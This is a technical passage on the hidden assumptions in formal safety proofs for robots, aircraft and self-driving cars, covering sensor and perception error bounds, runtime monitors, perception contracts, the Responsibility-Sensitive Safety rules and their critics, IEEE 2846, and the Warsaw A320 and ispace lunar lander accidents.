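Recordings from one robot on one floor in one season give little evidence about other robots, floors or seasons. Lützow and colleagues require the recorded runs to come from the same distribution as the runs in later use. They also applied their method to recordings of an industrial robot arm, using half-second windows from 34 trajectories. The statistical guarantee covers further windows drawn in the same way, so it doesn't extend to an arm doing a different job.

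*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that its method could distinguish between environments by the gap it measured for a walking robot. A gap measured in one place may therefore not hold in another. The gap can also change between seasons because of the effects of temperature and wear already described.

More recordings from the same robot don't solve this problem. Five hundred stops by one robot on one floor still sample only one robot and one floor. Suppose a developer instead picks 20 combinations of robot, floor and day at random from those that will occur in use, and records one stop in each. With W as the only scaling factor, the formula gives an average coverage of at least 95%. With five factors it guarantees only at least 76%, so a developer with few robots should use few factors to describe the model's uncertainty.

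A developer can also look for the worst case deliberately, by testing the most worn robot with the heaviest load, a nearly empty battery and a wet floor. This gives no statistical guarantee for everyday use, because the conditions aren't chosen at random. The argument relies on physics instead. If less grip always means a longer stop, a bound measured on the most slippery permitted floor also holds on the others. This is a good argument for braking, and the tests take far fewer runs than random sampling. It is weaker for effects such as vibration, which may be worst at an untested medium speed or load.

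## Checking what the proof takes on trust from sensors and neural networks

In the ground-robot model, the obstacle's position is a variable, o, and the controller reads its exact value. A real robot has to estimate where obstacles are from laser echoes or camera images, often with a neural network trained on examples. If the estimate is wrong, the program can apply the proved test `safe` correctly but to the wrong distance. A safety claim therefore also needs an argument about perception, meaning the sensors and the software that interprets their data.

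### Errors with a known bound

Mitsch and colleagues proved two more versions of passive safety, both for inexact sensors. In one, the robot's position is measured before every decision, and the measurement can be anywhere within Δp of the true position. The controller uses the measured position, while the robot moves from the true one. The real gap can be smaller than the measured gap by at most Δp, so the required distance grows by Δp. With an error of up to 0.2 m, the example robot needs 1.26 m at 1 m/s instead of 1.06 m.

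The existing theorem also covers an error in the obstacle's position if the developer enlarges the obstacle in the model by the size of the error. If that position may also be wrong by 0.2 m, the robot needs 1.46 m of clearance.

In the other version, the speed reading ŝ may be wrong by up to Δs, and the controller assumes the highest speed the reading allows:

`distance > (ŝ + Δs)²/2b + V(ŝ + Δs)/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(ŝ + Δs + V))`

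If the measured speed is 1 m/s and may be off by 0.2 m/s, the required distance is 1.30 m. This error adds 0.24 m at 1 m/s and 0.34 m at 2 m/s, whereas a position error adds the same distance at any speed.

Position errors matter most in tight spaces. At the door, with obstacles 0.25 m away that may move at 1 m/s, the example robot is not allowed to start if its position error is 0.2 m. If the obstacles stand still, the same error reduces its top speed from 0.72 m/s to about 0.2 m/s.

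Both theorems require the error in every reading to stay within the bound. Mitsch and colleagues suggest taking the bound from the sensor's specification or from measurements, but a specification may give only a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, 4.6% of them exceed a bound of 0.2 m. At ten readings a second, that happens every 2.2 seconds on average. An error would exceed a bound of 0.5 m only about once in two days of driving, if errors that large still follow the bell curve, which is hard to check.

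### Missed obstacles, phantoms and repeated errors

An error bound covers only obstacles that the sensors report. If a detector misses a glass door, there is no measured position for a 0.2 m error bound to apply to, and the program can't apply the test `safe` to the door. Passive orientation safety also permits collisions with anything "not visible".

A phantom is an obstacle that the detector reports when nothing is there, such as a reflection on a wet floor. Phantoms don't invalidate the safety theorem, because the robot is allowed to brake at any time, but they can keep the robot from ever reaching its goal. On a road, braking for a phantom also surprises the driver behind. The cruise-control theorem covers this case as long as the following car runs the proved controller and the car in front brakes no harder than B.

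The two sensor theorems hold for any pattern of errors within the bound, even for a sensor that always reads 0.2 m too far. The pattern matters when a developer argues that errors are rare. Suppose a detector overlooks obstacles in 10% of images, and the example robot approaches a stationary obstacle at 1 m/s, taking ten images a second. The obstacle comes into range at 5 m and must be detected by 0.41 m, which leaves time for about 45 images. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the obstacle in all 45 would be 1 in 10⁴⁵. But if the detector overlooks one obstacle in ten because of its colour, it will overlook that obstacle in every image, and the probability is 1 in 10.

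### Comparing readings with the equations of motion

While driving, a robot can't compare its readings with the true values, but it can check whether they are consistent with each other. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, used dL to derive such checks from a proved model. Each check runs on the robot as a small program, called a runtime monitor, which triggers a fallback, usually braking, when the readings fail the check.

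The simpler monitor checks each pair of successive readings. A pair passes if the model's equations can connect two true values, each within the sensor error Δ of its reading. Suppose an obstacle is modelled as moving at constant speed, and a robot measures its speed as 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 m/s, with an error of at most 0.1 m/s. Both pairs pass, since a true speed of 0.58 m/s fits the first two readings and 0.72 m/s fits the last two, but no constant speed fits all three. Because the monitor doesn't use earlier readings, the true value can drift from the prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps, which is 2.2 m/s after ten steps in this example.

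The improved monitor stores the range of true values that fit all the readings so far. After the first two readings, only speeds from 0.55 to 0.60 m/s remain possible, so the third reading triggers the fallback. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the system's invariant holds as long as this monitor passes and the controller chooses commands that are safe for every value still in the range.

Their theorems assume "non-faulty sensors", whose error never exceeds Δ. A sensor that always reads 0.3 m/s too low breaks this assumption, but its readings agree with one another and pass both checks. If an obstacle goes undetected, there are no readings of it to check. Mitsch and Platzer also derived a monitor for the ground robot with sensor error, but they ran simulations only for simpler models of aircraft, trains and a water tank.

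### What can replace the assumption of correct perception

A camera image has too many possible values for a prover to treat each pixel as a variable, and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a person. Researchers therefore replace the camera and the network with something simpler and prove the rest of the system safe, but each replacement adds its own assumption to the proof.

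| Approach | What replaces the camera and network | What must be true instead of "perception is correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | A set of permitted estimates for each true state | Estimates on the real robot stay within the set |
| Error-rate model | Random errors, at rates counted on test images | Test images resemble those in use, and successive errors are independent |
| Measurement-robust barrier function | An estimate with a bounded error | The bound holds at every decision |
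| Image generator | A second neural network that draws the images | The generator covers real scenes |
| Geometric transformations | A picture made of parts that move by known rules | Real scenes look like this, and the state is known during verification |
| Conformal prediction | An error bound calculated from recorded errors | New images come from the same conditions as the recorded ones |

### Perception contracts

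Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed perception contracts. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a map from each true state to the set of estimates that the perception software may produce. The map must meet two conditions. Conformance means that the real software's estimates lie in that set for all the states and surroundings under consideration. Correctness means that the system is safe whichever permitted estimates the controller receives.

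For the example robot, a contract might allow distance estimates to be off by 5 cm plus 10% of the true distance. A reading above 1.21 m then guarantees that the obstacle is more than 1.06 m away. With a constant error bound, the developer would have to use the largest error in the sensor's 5 m range, 0.55 m, and the robot would need a reading of 1.61 m for the same guarantee. A contract can also specify when the detector may report nothing, for example only if every obstacle is at least 3 m away.

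Li and colleagues learn contracts from images for which they know the true state. One regression calculates the typical estimate for each state, and another calculates a radius around that estimate that contains a chosen share of the samples. A larger radius improves conformance but makes correctness harder to prove. If the proof fails, their algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions in which perception is worst, and learns a tighter contract for what remains.

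Li and colleagues applied this method to an automatic landing system. A neural network finds reference points on the runway in camera images, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from touchdown and has to stay in a corridor that narrows towards the runway. Li and colleagues varied the brightness and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a set of lighting conditions and a contract for which the aircraft provably stays in the corridor.

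The discarded conditions included nearly normal brightness with a sun angle of about 14° to 23°, which produced so much glare that the network couldn't find the reference points. In dimmer light, the same sun angle helped. Eight of the ten simulated landings in discarded conditions left the corridor, while all 30 landings in the approved conditions stayed inside.

But the theorem requires every estimate to lie within the contract, and only 92.4% of the samples did. In the 30 approved landings, 98.6% did, but 410 of about 30,000 estimates still fell outside, an average of 14 per landing. The theorem doesn't cover a landing with even one such estimate. The 30 successes are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the aircraft tolerates these errors, though they are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

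The gap was wider in Li and colleagues' second study, of a drone that flies through a series of gates. The drone's perception was so sensitive to fog and light that they aimed for only 70% conformance. They reached 72.4%. In simulation, all 20 flights in the approved conditions were safe, compared with 1 of 20 in other conditions.

So the method can show a developer where not to fly, even though its guarantee doesn't strictly apply. The statistics also have a weakness, because Li and colleagues fitted the contract to the same samples they used to check it. They calculated that they needed about 34,500 samples to claim conformance to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, and they used 40,000. But the inequality behind the 34,500 figure is for a contract chosen before the samples are drawn. A developer can avoid this problem by testing the finished contract on fresh images.

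Both studies ran the real perception software on simulated images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee makes sense only if the images encountered in operation come from the same distribution as the sampled images. Snow on the runway would break this assumption if none of the samples included it.

### Using a contract while the robot drives

A contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state, but a driving robot knows the estimate and needs the possible true states. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes contracts that take an estimate and bound its error. For the example contract, a reading of 1.20 m means the obstacle is between 1.05 m and 1.39 m away. At 1 m/s the robot needs 1.06 m, so it has to brake.

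In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tried this on a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another car. One neural network, YOLO, finds the car in front, and another, LaneNet, finds the lane. A third network takes their estimates and returns a range of possible true states. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. Miao and colleagues proved that the car stays safe if the range always contains the true state and if any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

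The tests covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller in the driving simulator CARLA. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the neural networks YOLO and LaneNet, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the car in front or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average.

Miao and colleagues traced the remaining 12 failures to moments when the range didn't contain the true state. That also happened for 8.8% of their test data, so a wrong range doesn't always lead to a crash. All the controllers used the same perception networks, but nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering method and none involved the simplest one. How a controller reacts to a wrong estimate therefore probably matters too.

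The assumption about risk suits braking, because a robot that can stop before a near obstacle can also stop before a far one. It is doubtful for steering. If a car may be either 0.3 m left or 0.3 m right of its lane's centre, both positions are equally far from the centre, but the steering command that corrects one makes the other worse.

### Error rates in place of the camera

Boeing's experimental system TaxiNet has become a common test case for verifying perception. A camera on an aircraft's right wing photographs the runway or taxiway, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle relative to that line. A simple controller then steers the aircraft back towards the centreline.

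In Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates. They sorted headings into three classes and counted how often the network confused them on 11,108 images:

| True class | Network reports 0 | Network reports 1 | Network reports 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
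| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the model, the aircraft moves, the perception component draws an estimate at random according to these rates, and the controller responds. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 m from the centreline or turns by more than 35°. The size of the model doesn't depend on the size of the network. Developers usually have such tables already.

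The 0% in the table comes from 2,101 images, so the true error rate could still be about 0.14%. A model that uses zero leaves out every run in which this error occurs. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also experimented with confidence intervals, which turn the uncertainty in the counts into a range for the final probability.

More images can't remove the assumption that each estimate depends only on the aircraft's current state. For class 2, the network is wrong 48.4% of the time. If errors were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 2.7%, but if the cause is a shadow that lasts for all five images, it is close to 48%. The same assumption affects a safeguard in the study, a check on the network that rejects 17.9% of images, after which the aircraft takes another picture. If rejections were independent, three in a row would happen 0.6% of the time, but a picture taken a moment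 later looks almost the same, so the real rate is probably higher.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that a model with a limited number of states has to group distances together even though detection gets harder with distance. If a detector finds an obstacle in 99% of images at 1 m and 90% at 2 m, an average of about 95% for the whole range is too optimistic for a car at 2 m.

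Their model uses a range of detection rates for each group to account for the limited number of images and the differences within the group. They proved that, with high probability, the calculated chance of safety is no higher than the true one. They tested this in CARLA on an emergency braking system that used the detector YOLO11, and their models, unlike simpler ones, were conservative. The model centers on missed detections, which an error bound does not cover.

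What "verified" means for TaxiNet depends on the requirement, which differs between studies. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), researchers used simulated runs of 30 seconds to test Boeing's requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The 8 m limit in the later study is much easier to meet. *SAVER* (2024) describes a third requirement, that an aircraft starting 5 m off the centreline should, with 90% probability, be within 1 m of it after taxiing for 100 m. The aircraft did not meet this requirement when random noise was added to every pixel.

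### Choosing commands that allow for the error

The methods so far check a controller that already exists. A control barrier function instead restricts the commands a controller may issue. For the example robot and a wall, let h be the distance minus s²/2b, which is the distance that would remain if the robot braked to a stop now. The robot is safe while h is positive. A typical rule lets h shrink at a rate of at most 2h per second. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never reaches zero.

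When the robot is moving at 1 m/s and is 0.75 m from the wall, h is 0.5 m and may shrink at up to 1 m/s. Driving at constant speed shrinks h at exactly this rate, so the robot may hold its speed but not accelerate. If the wall could be 0.2 m closer than measured, h might be only 0.3 m, and the limit falls to 0.6 m/s. The robot must then brake at 0.8 m/s² or more.

Sarah Dean and colleagues developed measurement-robust control barrier functions, which build this margin into the rule. At each decision, an optimization program searches for a command that satisfies the rule for every state within the error bound. The margin also grows with the strength of the command, because an error in the estimated state may also cause an error in the command's predicted effect.

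The guarantee depends on the error bound, as it does in the dL theorems. Li and colleagues describe this line of work as dealing with simple perception noise. The basic rule also assumes the robot can adjust its command continuously. A robot that updates its command only every 0.1 s needs an extra margin for its reaction time.

### Why robustness to pixel changes is not enough

Many verification tools prove that a neural network's output barely changes when every pixel of a given image changes slightly. This is useful against certain kinds of noise and deliberate manipulation, but it doesn't establish that the original output was right, because a network that outputs "no obstacle" for every image would pass the same check.

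Such proofs also leave out most of the changes a moving camera produces. If the camera turns slightly, a white line on a dark floor shifts sideways, and pixels along its edge change from black to white. A bound that allowed every pixel to change that much would allow every possible image. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) make this argument in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* and conclude that a proof should start from the movements that change the image.

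### Images from a generator

One way to do this is to train a second neural network to generate the image the camera would see, given the robot's state and a few numbers representing variations such as lighting. Connecting this network to the perception network creates a larger one with only a handful of inputs. Verification tools can then calculate every output it could produce for a range of states, without treating each pixel as an independent variable.

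Sydney Katz and colleagues applied this idea to a taxiing aircraft in 2022. Their guarantee covers only the images the generator can produce, so they also measured how well these represent plausible camera images. Estornell and colleagues object that a learned generator may leave out images the real camera produces, which could make the calculated set of future states too small. If a generator hasn't learned to produce images of a person in dark clothes at night, the proof doesn't cover that case. Comparing generated images with recordings can reveal such gaps, but only for recorded scenes.

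### Images from geometry

Estornell and colleagues avoid a learned generator by calculating how the picture changes. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut the scene into parts, such as a cart and the pole balanced on it, and record which pixels belong to each.
2. Describe how each part moves in the image when the state changes. For example, the pole's angle determines how far its pixels rotate.
3. For a range of states, calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, and put the parts back together.
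4. Calculate which commands the network can give for images within these limits, and which states can follow.
5. Repeat from the new range of states.

The result is guaranteed to contain every state the modelled system can reach. The method was tested on three standard simulated tasks: a pole on a cart, a pendulum and a two-part swinging arm. The networks chose commands directly from images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. Calculating the limits for one range of images took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for the arm. The predicted ranges were useful for several steps but widened with each one, and they tended to be wider for larger images.

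These tasks suit the method unusually well, because each picture consists of a few rigid shapes on a plain background. By contrast, a person walking down a corridor changes shape, casts a shadow and disappears behind a door. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a scene that divides into parts and a state that is known during verification. They add that real-world use would require further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

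### Error bounds from recorded errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns recorded errors into a bound for the next one. It needs no knowledge of how the network works. A developer collects n images with known distances, calculates the network's error for each, and sorts the errors by size. The bound is the error at position

`k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉`

where α is the acceptable share of errors beyond the bound and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 images and α = 1%, the bound is the 990th smallest error. If the next image comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its error stays within the bound with a probability of at least 99%. Suppose the bound is 0.2 m. The developer can use it as Δp, and the example robot again needs 1.26 m.

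However, if 1% of images have errors beyond the bound, a robot that takes ten images a second will exceed it once every ten seconds on average. It is more useful to record whole drives and keep only the largest error from each. With 99 recorded drives, the largest of these 99 errors is a bound that holds throughout the next drive with a probability of at least 99%. This also solves the problem of errors that repeat from one image to the next, because each drive counts only once.

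This method can include missed detections if the developer counts each one as an infinite error. If the detector misses the obstacle in ten or more of the 999 images, the 990th smallest error is infinite, and no finite distance satisfies the guarantee. With nine or fewer misses, the bound is finite, and the misses are among the 1% of errors that the guarantee allows to exceed it. If the developer leaves misses out of the calculation because they have no distance to compare, the bound is smaller and doesn't cover them.

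Like the failure rates from statistical verification in simulation, the 1% is an average over all conditions. If 5% of the images were taken at dusk, the error could exceed the bound in 20% of those and in none of the daylight images. The developer of a robot that works mainly at dusk should calculate a separate bound from dusk images, though this requires many more of them.

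## Checking what is assumed about people, other vehicles and the place

A robot can't control the people around it, so a proof about the robot has to assume limits on what they do. Others are responsible for staying within those limits, and the robot is proved to avoid collisions as long as they do. If they don't, the theorem no longer applies. Proofs of passive safety assume that obstacles move no faster than V, and the ACAS X proofs assume that pilots comply within seconds.

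Suppose a developer sets V to 1 m/s for the example robot, and a child runs towards it at 3 m/s. The robot is allowed to start accelerating when it has 1.06 m of room. The child reaches it about 0.27 s later, while the robot is still moving at almost 0.8 m/s. With V set to 3 m/s, the robot would have needed 2.36 m of room before it could accelerate.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules of this kind for road traffic are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving cars and belonged to the chip maker Intel. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with a car surrounded by others on a motorway. Nothing its driver does can guarantee that nobody will hit it, short of staying in the car park. They therefore aim for a weaker property, that the car never causes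 an accident. Their standard is the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turn it into five rules:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't take the right of way if others don't give it.
- Be careful where the view is limited.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving, combined with permission to drive assertively. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that there are no accidents if every road user follows the rules and the assumptions hold. They prefer a proof to test mileage because showing that a car causes at most one fatality in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software.

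For the first rule, they calculate how much room a car needs behind another:

`gap = vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/2b − u²/2B`

This is the 2011 cruise-control formula with its terms rearranged. The follower has speed v and brakes at b or more, while the car in front has speed u and never brakes harder than B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. When the gap becomes too small, the follower must brake after its reaction time and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again.

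The gap a car needs to avoid hitting the one in front can vary greatly at the same speed, depending on what is assumed about brakes and road. In one example, both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The follower reacts within 0.5 s, may accelerate at up to 0.3g until then, and brakes at 0.5g or more, while the car in front brakes at 0.7g at most. In the worst case, the follower covers 12.9 m before it brakes and 71.4 m while braking. The car in front covers 45.5 m, so the gap must be at least 38.8 m.

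| Situation | Follower brakes at no less than | Front car brakes at no more than | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.5g | 0.7g | 39 m |
| Front car has better brakes | 0.5g | 1g | 52 m |
| Front car hits something and stops dead | 0.5g | no limit | 84 m |
| Both drive down a 10% slope | 0.4g | 0.6g | 49 m |
| Road is slippery under the follower only | 0.3g | 0.7g | 86 m |
| Road is equally slippery under both | 0.3g | 0.3g | 26 m |
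| Follower is on ice, front car on a good road | 0.05g | 1g | 695 m |

The two-second rule that many drivers learn gives 50 m at this speed, which is enough in some of these situations and far too little in others. A slippery road can even reduce the required gap, because the car in front also takes longer to stop. What matters most is the difference between the two cars, so an average friction value for the road isn't enough to choose the right row. (The figure for ice is somewhat pessimistic, since a car on ice can't accelerate at 0.3g either. Without that acceleration, it is about 630 m.)

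Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that an accident can happen if the front car brakes harder than B. But a following car that allowed for braking of any strength would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet, icy or snowy roads.

### Koopman's criticism

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what it would take to know these values on a real road. Koopman specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, and Weast worked for Intel, which funded the study. They confirmed the formula for common situations but objected that its inputs vary, often in ways the car can't observe.

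The follower has no information about how well the car in front can brake. The front car's owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres, and even the strength of the driver's leg matters. The follower's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn, and it brakes less well in a bend or downhill. The two cars can also be on different surfaces. After snowfall, the front car may brake in a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

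Assuming the worst about everything doesn't solve the problem. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley in which the front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back and hits the car behind it at the bottom. Hardly any following distance would be long enough to prevent this, and nobody would accept a kilometre between cars on a warm summer day.

The formula for safe following distance also has a gap. Suppose a developer knows that the lorry ahead can't brake harder than 0.5g and that the car behind it can brake at 1g or more. The formula then gives a negative distance, which allows the car to drive right up to the lorry's bumper. But if the lorry brakes, the car keeps accelerating for half a second and hits it before the car's stronger brakes can take effect. The corrected formula requires a distance of 2.6 m. Mobileye's proof assumes that the car's guaranteed braking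 is weaker than the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead, but this condition appears only inside the proof, so someone who copies the formula can easily miss it.

### Dividing the road into smaller domains

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing it into micro-domains, such as dry flat road or icy hill, each with fixed bounds on braking and other values. The car keeps the gap to the car ahead calculated for its current micro-domain, and switches micro-domains when conditions change. In their example, with both cars at 25 m/s, the gaps range from 1.4 m to 727 m.

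The proof then holds within each micro-domain, and the only uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right one. This helps because a developer can test how often the car selects the wrong micro-domain, which answers the objection, anticipated by Koopman and colleagues, that the approach only moves the uncertainty around. But they leave the mathematics of this selection to future work, and a car that fails to detect ice still leaves a gap hundreds of metres too short.

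They suggest that the selection should use expectations as well as observations. A car should switch to a cautious micro-domain before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it hasn't detected ice. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should slow down in case a child follows. Other researchers have worked on the values themselves. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, lists a study that calibrated them on recordings of everyday driving.

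### What it is reasonable to assume

In April 2022, IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of automated driving systems must consider in a set of traffic scenarios. The assumptions cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable". IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) raises the question of whether a developer must expect a person beside the road to jump into it at any moment, or may rely on experience of what people do.

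Weast chaired the group that wrote the standard. When he stepped down, IEEE (2022) named an acting chair from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Developers are more likely to use the standard if such companies are involved, but these companies also benefit from assumptions that let their cars drive briskly. An amendment approved in 2025 adds scenarios and, as IEEE (2024) announced, more types of road user.

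The standard only partly addresses Koopman's criticism. It establishes which assumptions a developer has to consider but doesn't set their values, so two developers could follow it and use different values of B. A separate guide, IEEE 3321, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, describes ways to choose values from the type of scenario and information about the road. According to the IEEE working group, the standard also leaves out errors in perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. A buyer who hears that a car follows IEEE 2846 should ask for the list of values and the data behind them.

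### Proving the rules in KeYmaera X

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, modelled RSS in dL and used KeYmaera X to prove that the distances RSS requires prevent collisions between two cars in the same lane. For cars driving in the same direction, the invariant is that if the follower brakes now, it will stop behind the point where the front car can stop.

RSS requires cars driving towards each other to both brake. The required gap is the sum of the distances each needs to react and stop. Two example robots that meet head-on at 1 m/s would need 0.82 m, less than the 1.06 m for passive safety, because each relies on the other to brake. If one keeps moving at 1 m/s instead, they collide while the other is still moving at 0.4 m/s.

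Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distances are the smallest possible. If the cars start with even slightly less room, at least one run of the model ends in a collision. This is good for traffic flow, but the formula includes no spare distance to make up for a front car that brakes harder than B in the worst case.

A proved model allows many different controllers, so Strauss and Mitsch next chose a specific behaviour. They took the most demanding case for free driving, in which the follower accelerates as hard as allowed while the front car brakes as hard as allowed. They proved that this behaviour refines the model, meaning that it does only what the model allows. They then translated such programs into Python for simulation.

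One simulation used a deliberately faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step after the gap had become too small. A runtime monitor derived from the model raised an alarm at that step, and braking then would have prevented the crash that followed. In another simulation, increasing the reaction time from 1 to 6 made two oncoming cars stop much farther apart. Tests like these help a developer find programming errors and choose values, but they provide no evidence about real roads because the simulated cars follow the same equations as the model.

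Those equations leave out tyre friction, and the theorem applies only when b is smaller than B, which excludes the lorry example. The theorem also covers only motion along the lane, not cutting in, right of way or limited visibility. The study shows that the distances follow from the assumed values, but it does not answer Koopman's question of whether anyone can know those values.

The printed version also contains slips. The safe-distance formula omits the squared reaction time from the term for the distance gained by accelerating, and a missing minus sign makes the front car speed up in a dangerous situation. Anyone who wants to reuse the result should ask for the model file that KeYmaera X checked.

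### A landing that the software didn't recognise

Two accidents show what can happen when software acts on a false built-in assumption about its surroundings. Neither program had a formal proof, so the accidents are evidence of how such assumptions fail but not of how proofs do.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in a storm and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. After touchdown, an airliner brakes with spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift, and with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Because they would be dangerous in flight, the A320's software released them only when it recognised a landing. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

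- The spoilers needed a load of at least 6,300 kg on each of the two main landing gear legs, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both.
- The thrust reversers needed the load on both legs.
- The wheel brakes had a separate condition and needed the wheels on both legs to be turning fast enough.

The crew had heard a warning of sudden wind changes and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked the aircraft to the right against an expected crosswind. The right leg touched the runway 770 m from its start, and the left leg touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then, neither the spoilers nor the reversers worked, and the crew had no way to override the software. The wheel brakes started working about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the 2,800 m runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m beyond it.

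Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the landing, using estimates where data were missing. At 149 knots, the wings still produced so much lift that the landing gear carried only 9.3 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes, less than the 12.6 tonnes that the two main legs together needed to register a landing. Even a level landing would have delayed the spoilers and reversers by about four seconds. Wheel speed was meant to be a second way to recognise a landing, but that condition was not met either, because the lightly loaded tyres slid on the flooded runway instead of spinning up.

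According to the official report, the crew's decisions caused the accident, and the aircraft's design limited their use of the brakes. The tailwind was well above the permitted 10 knots, and the crew could still have aborted the landing. Leyman declined to single out one cause. He calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 m to stop, but would have needed only 2,745 m if the spoilers and reversers could have been released with just one main leg and the nose wheel on the ground. Keeping to the airline's limits for speed and tailwind would also have prevented the accident.

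A theorem that the spoilers never deploy in flight could have been true throughout this landing. The system lacked a different property, that the spoilers always deploy once the aircraft is on the ground. Proving that property would have required stating how much weight rests on the wheels after any permitted landing. The investigators recommended that Airbus consider letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the software's conditions aren't met.

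### A crater on a new route

On 26 April 2023, a lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for the last moments before touchdown. Its software estimated its altitude as zero, but the lander was about 5 km above the surface. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell.

ispace (2023) traced the error to the moment when the lander crossed the rim of a crater. The ground dropped by about 3 km, so the measured altitude rose sharply. The software compared each measurement with its own estimate and rejected large differences as sensor faults. From then on it ignored the altitude sensor, although the reading was correct, as Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, notes.

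The filter was a sensible precaution against a broken sensor, and it resembles the monitors that compare a robot's readings with its equations of motion. Such a check relies on a model of the surroundings as well as the machine, and the model here had no cliff that high. ispace had changed the landing site after its main design review in February 2021, and its later simulations didn't adequately include the terrain on the new route. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* reports that the company chose the Atlas crater because it seemed a more interesting destination. The change of site made the filter unsafe without any change to the code.

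### An operating domain that a user can check

If a manual permits a robot in "normal indoor environments", a hospital manager has nothing specific to check. Koopman and colleagues require a micro-domain to have precise bounds, observable conditions, a physical test of the worst case, and a defined response for when the vehicle is outside it. For the example robot, a corridor where obstacles may come within 1.25 m could have four micro-domains, each with its own top speed.

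| People in the corridor | Dry floor, b = 2 m/s² | Wet floor, b = 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Move at up to 1 m/s | 1.16 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| Move at up to 3 m/s | 0.44 m/s | 0.19 m/s |

With a single domain for the whole building, the robot would have to move at 0.19 m/s everywhere. With four, it can go faster, but someone has to make sure that it uses the right row and column. The robot can't observe whether a child is about to run, so the choice should depend on whether children can be present, for example during visiting hours. The robot also has to slow down before it reaches the wet floor.

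The hospital can check the main conditions with a stopwatch, a tape measure and a cardboard box.

| Condition | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reacts and stops within 0.35 m from 1 m/s, with its heaviest load | As the robot crosses a marked line, push a box into its path half a metre ahead and measure how far past the line it stops; repeat on every type of floor | Use the wet-floor speeds if the robot stops within 0.60 m; otherwise, take it out of service |
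| Nobody moves faster than 1 m/s | Time people over 10 m; nobody should take less than 10 s | Use the speeds for 3 m/s |
| The sensors detect everything on the route | Walk the route and test glass doors, dark furniture and hanging objects | Mark or remove the object, or close the route |
| The robot stays on the route that staff have checked | Compare the robot's map with the checked plan | Stop the robot until staff have repeated the checks |

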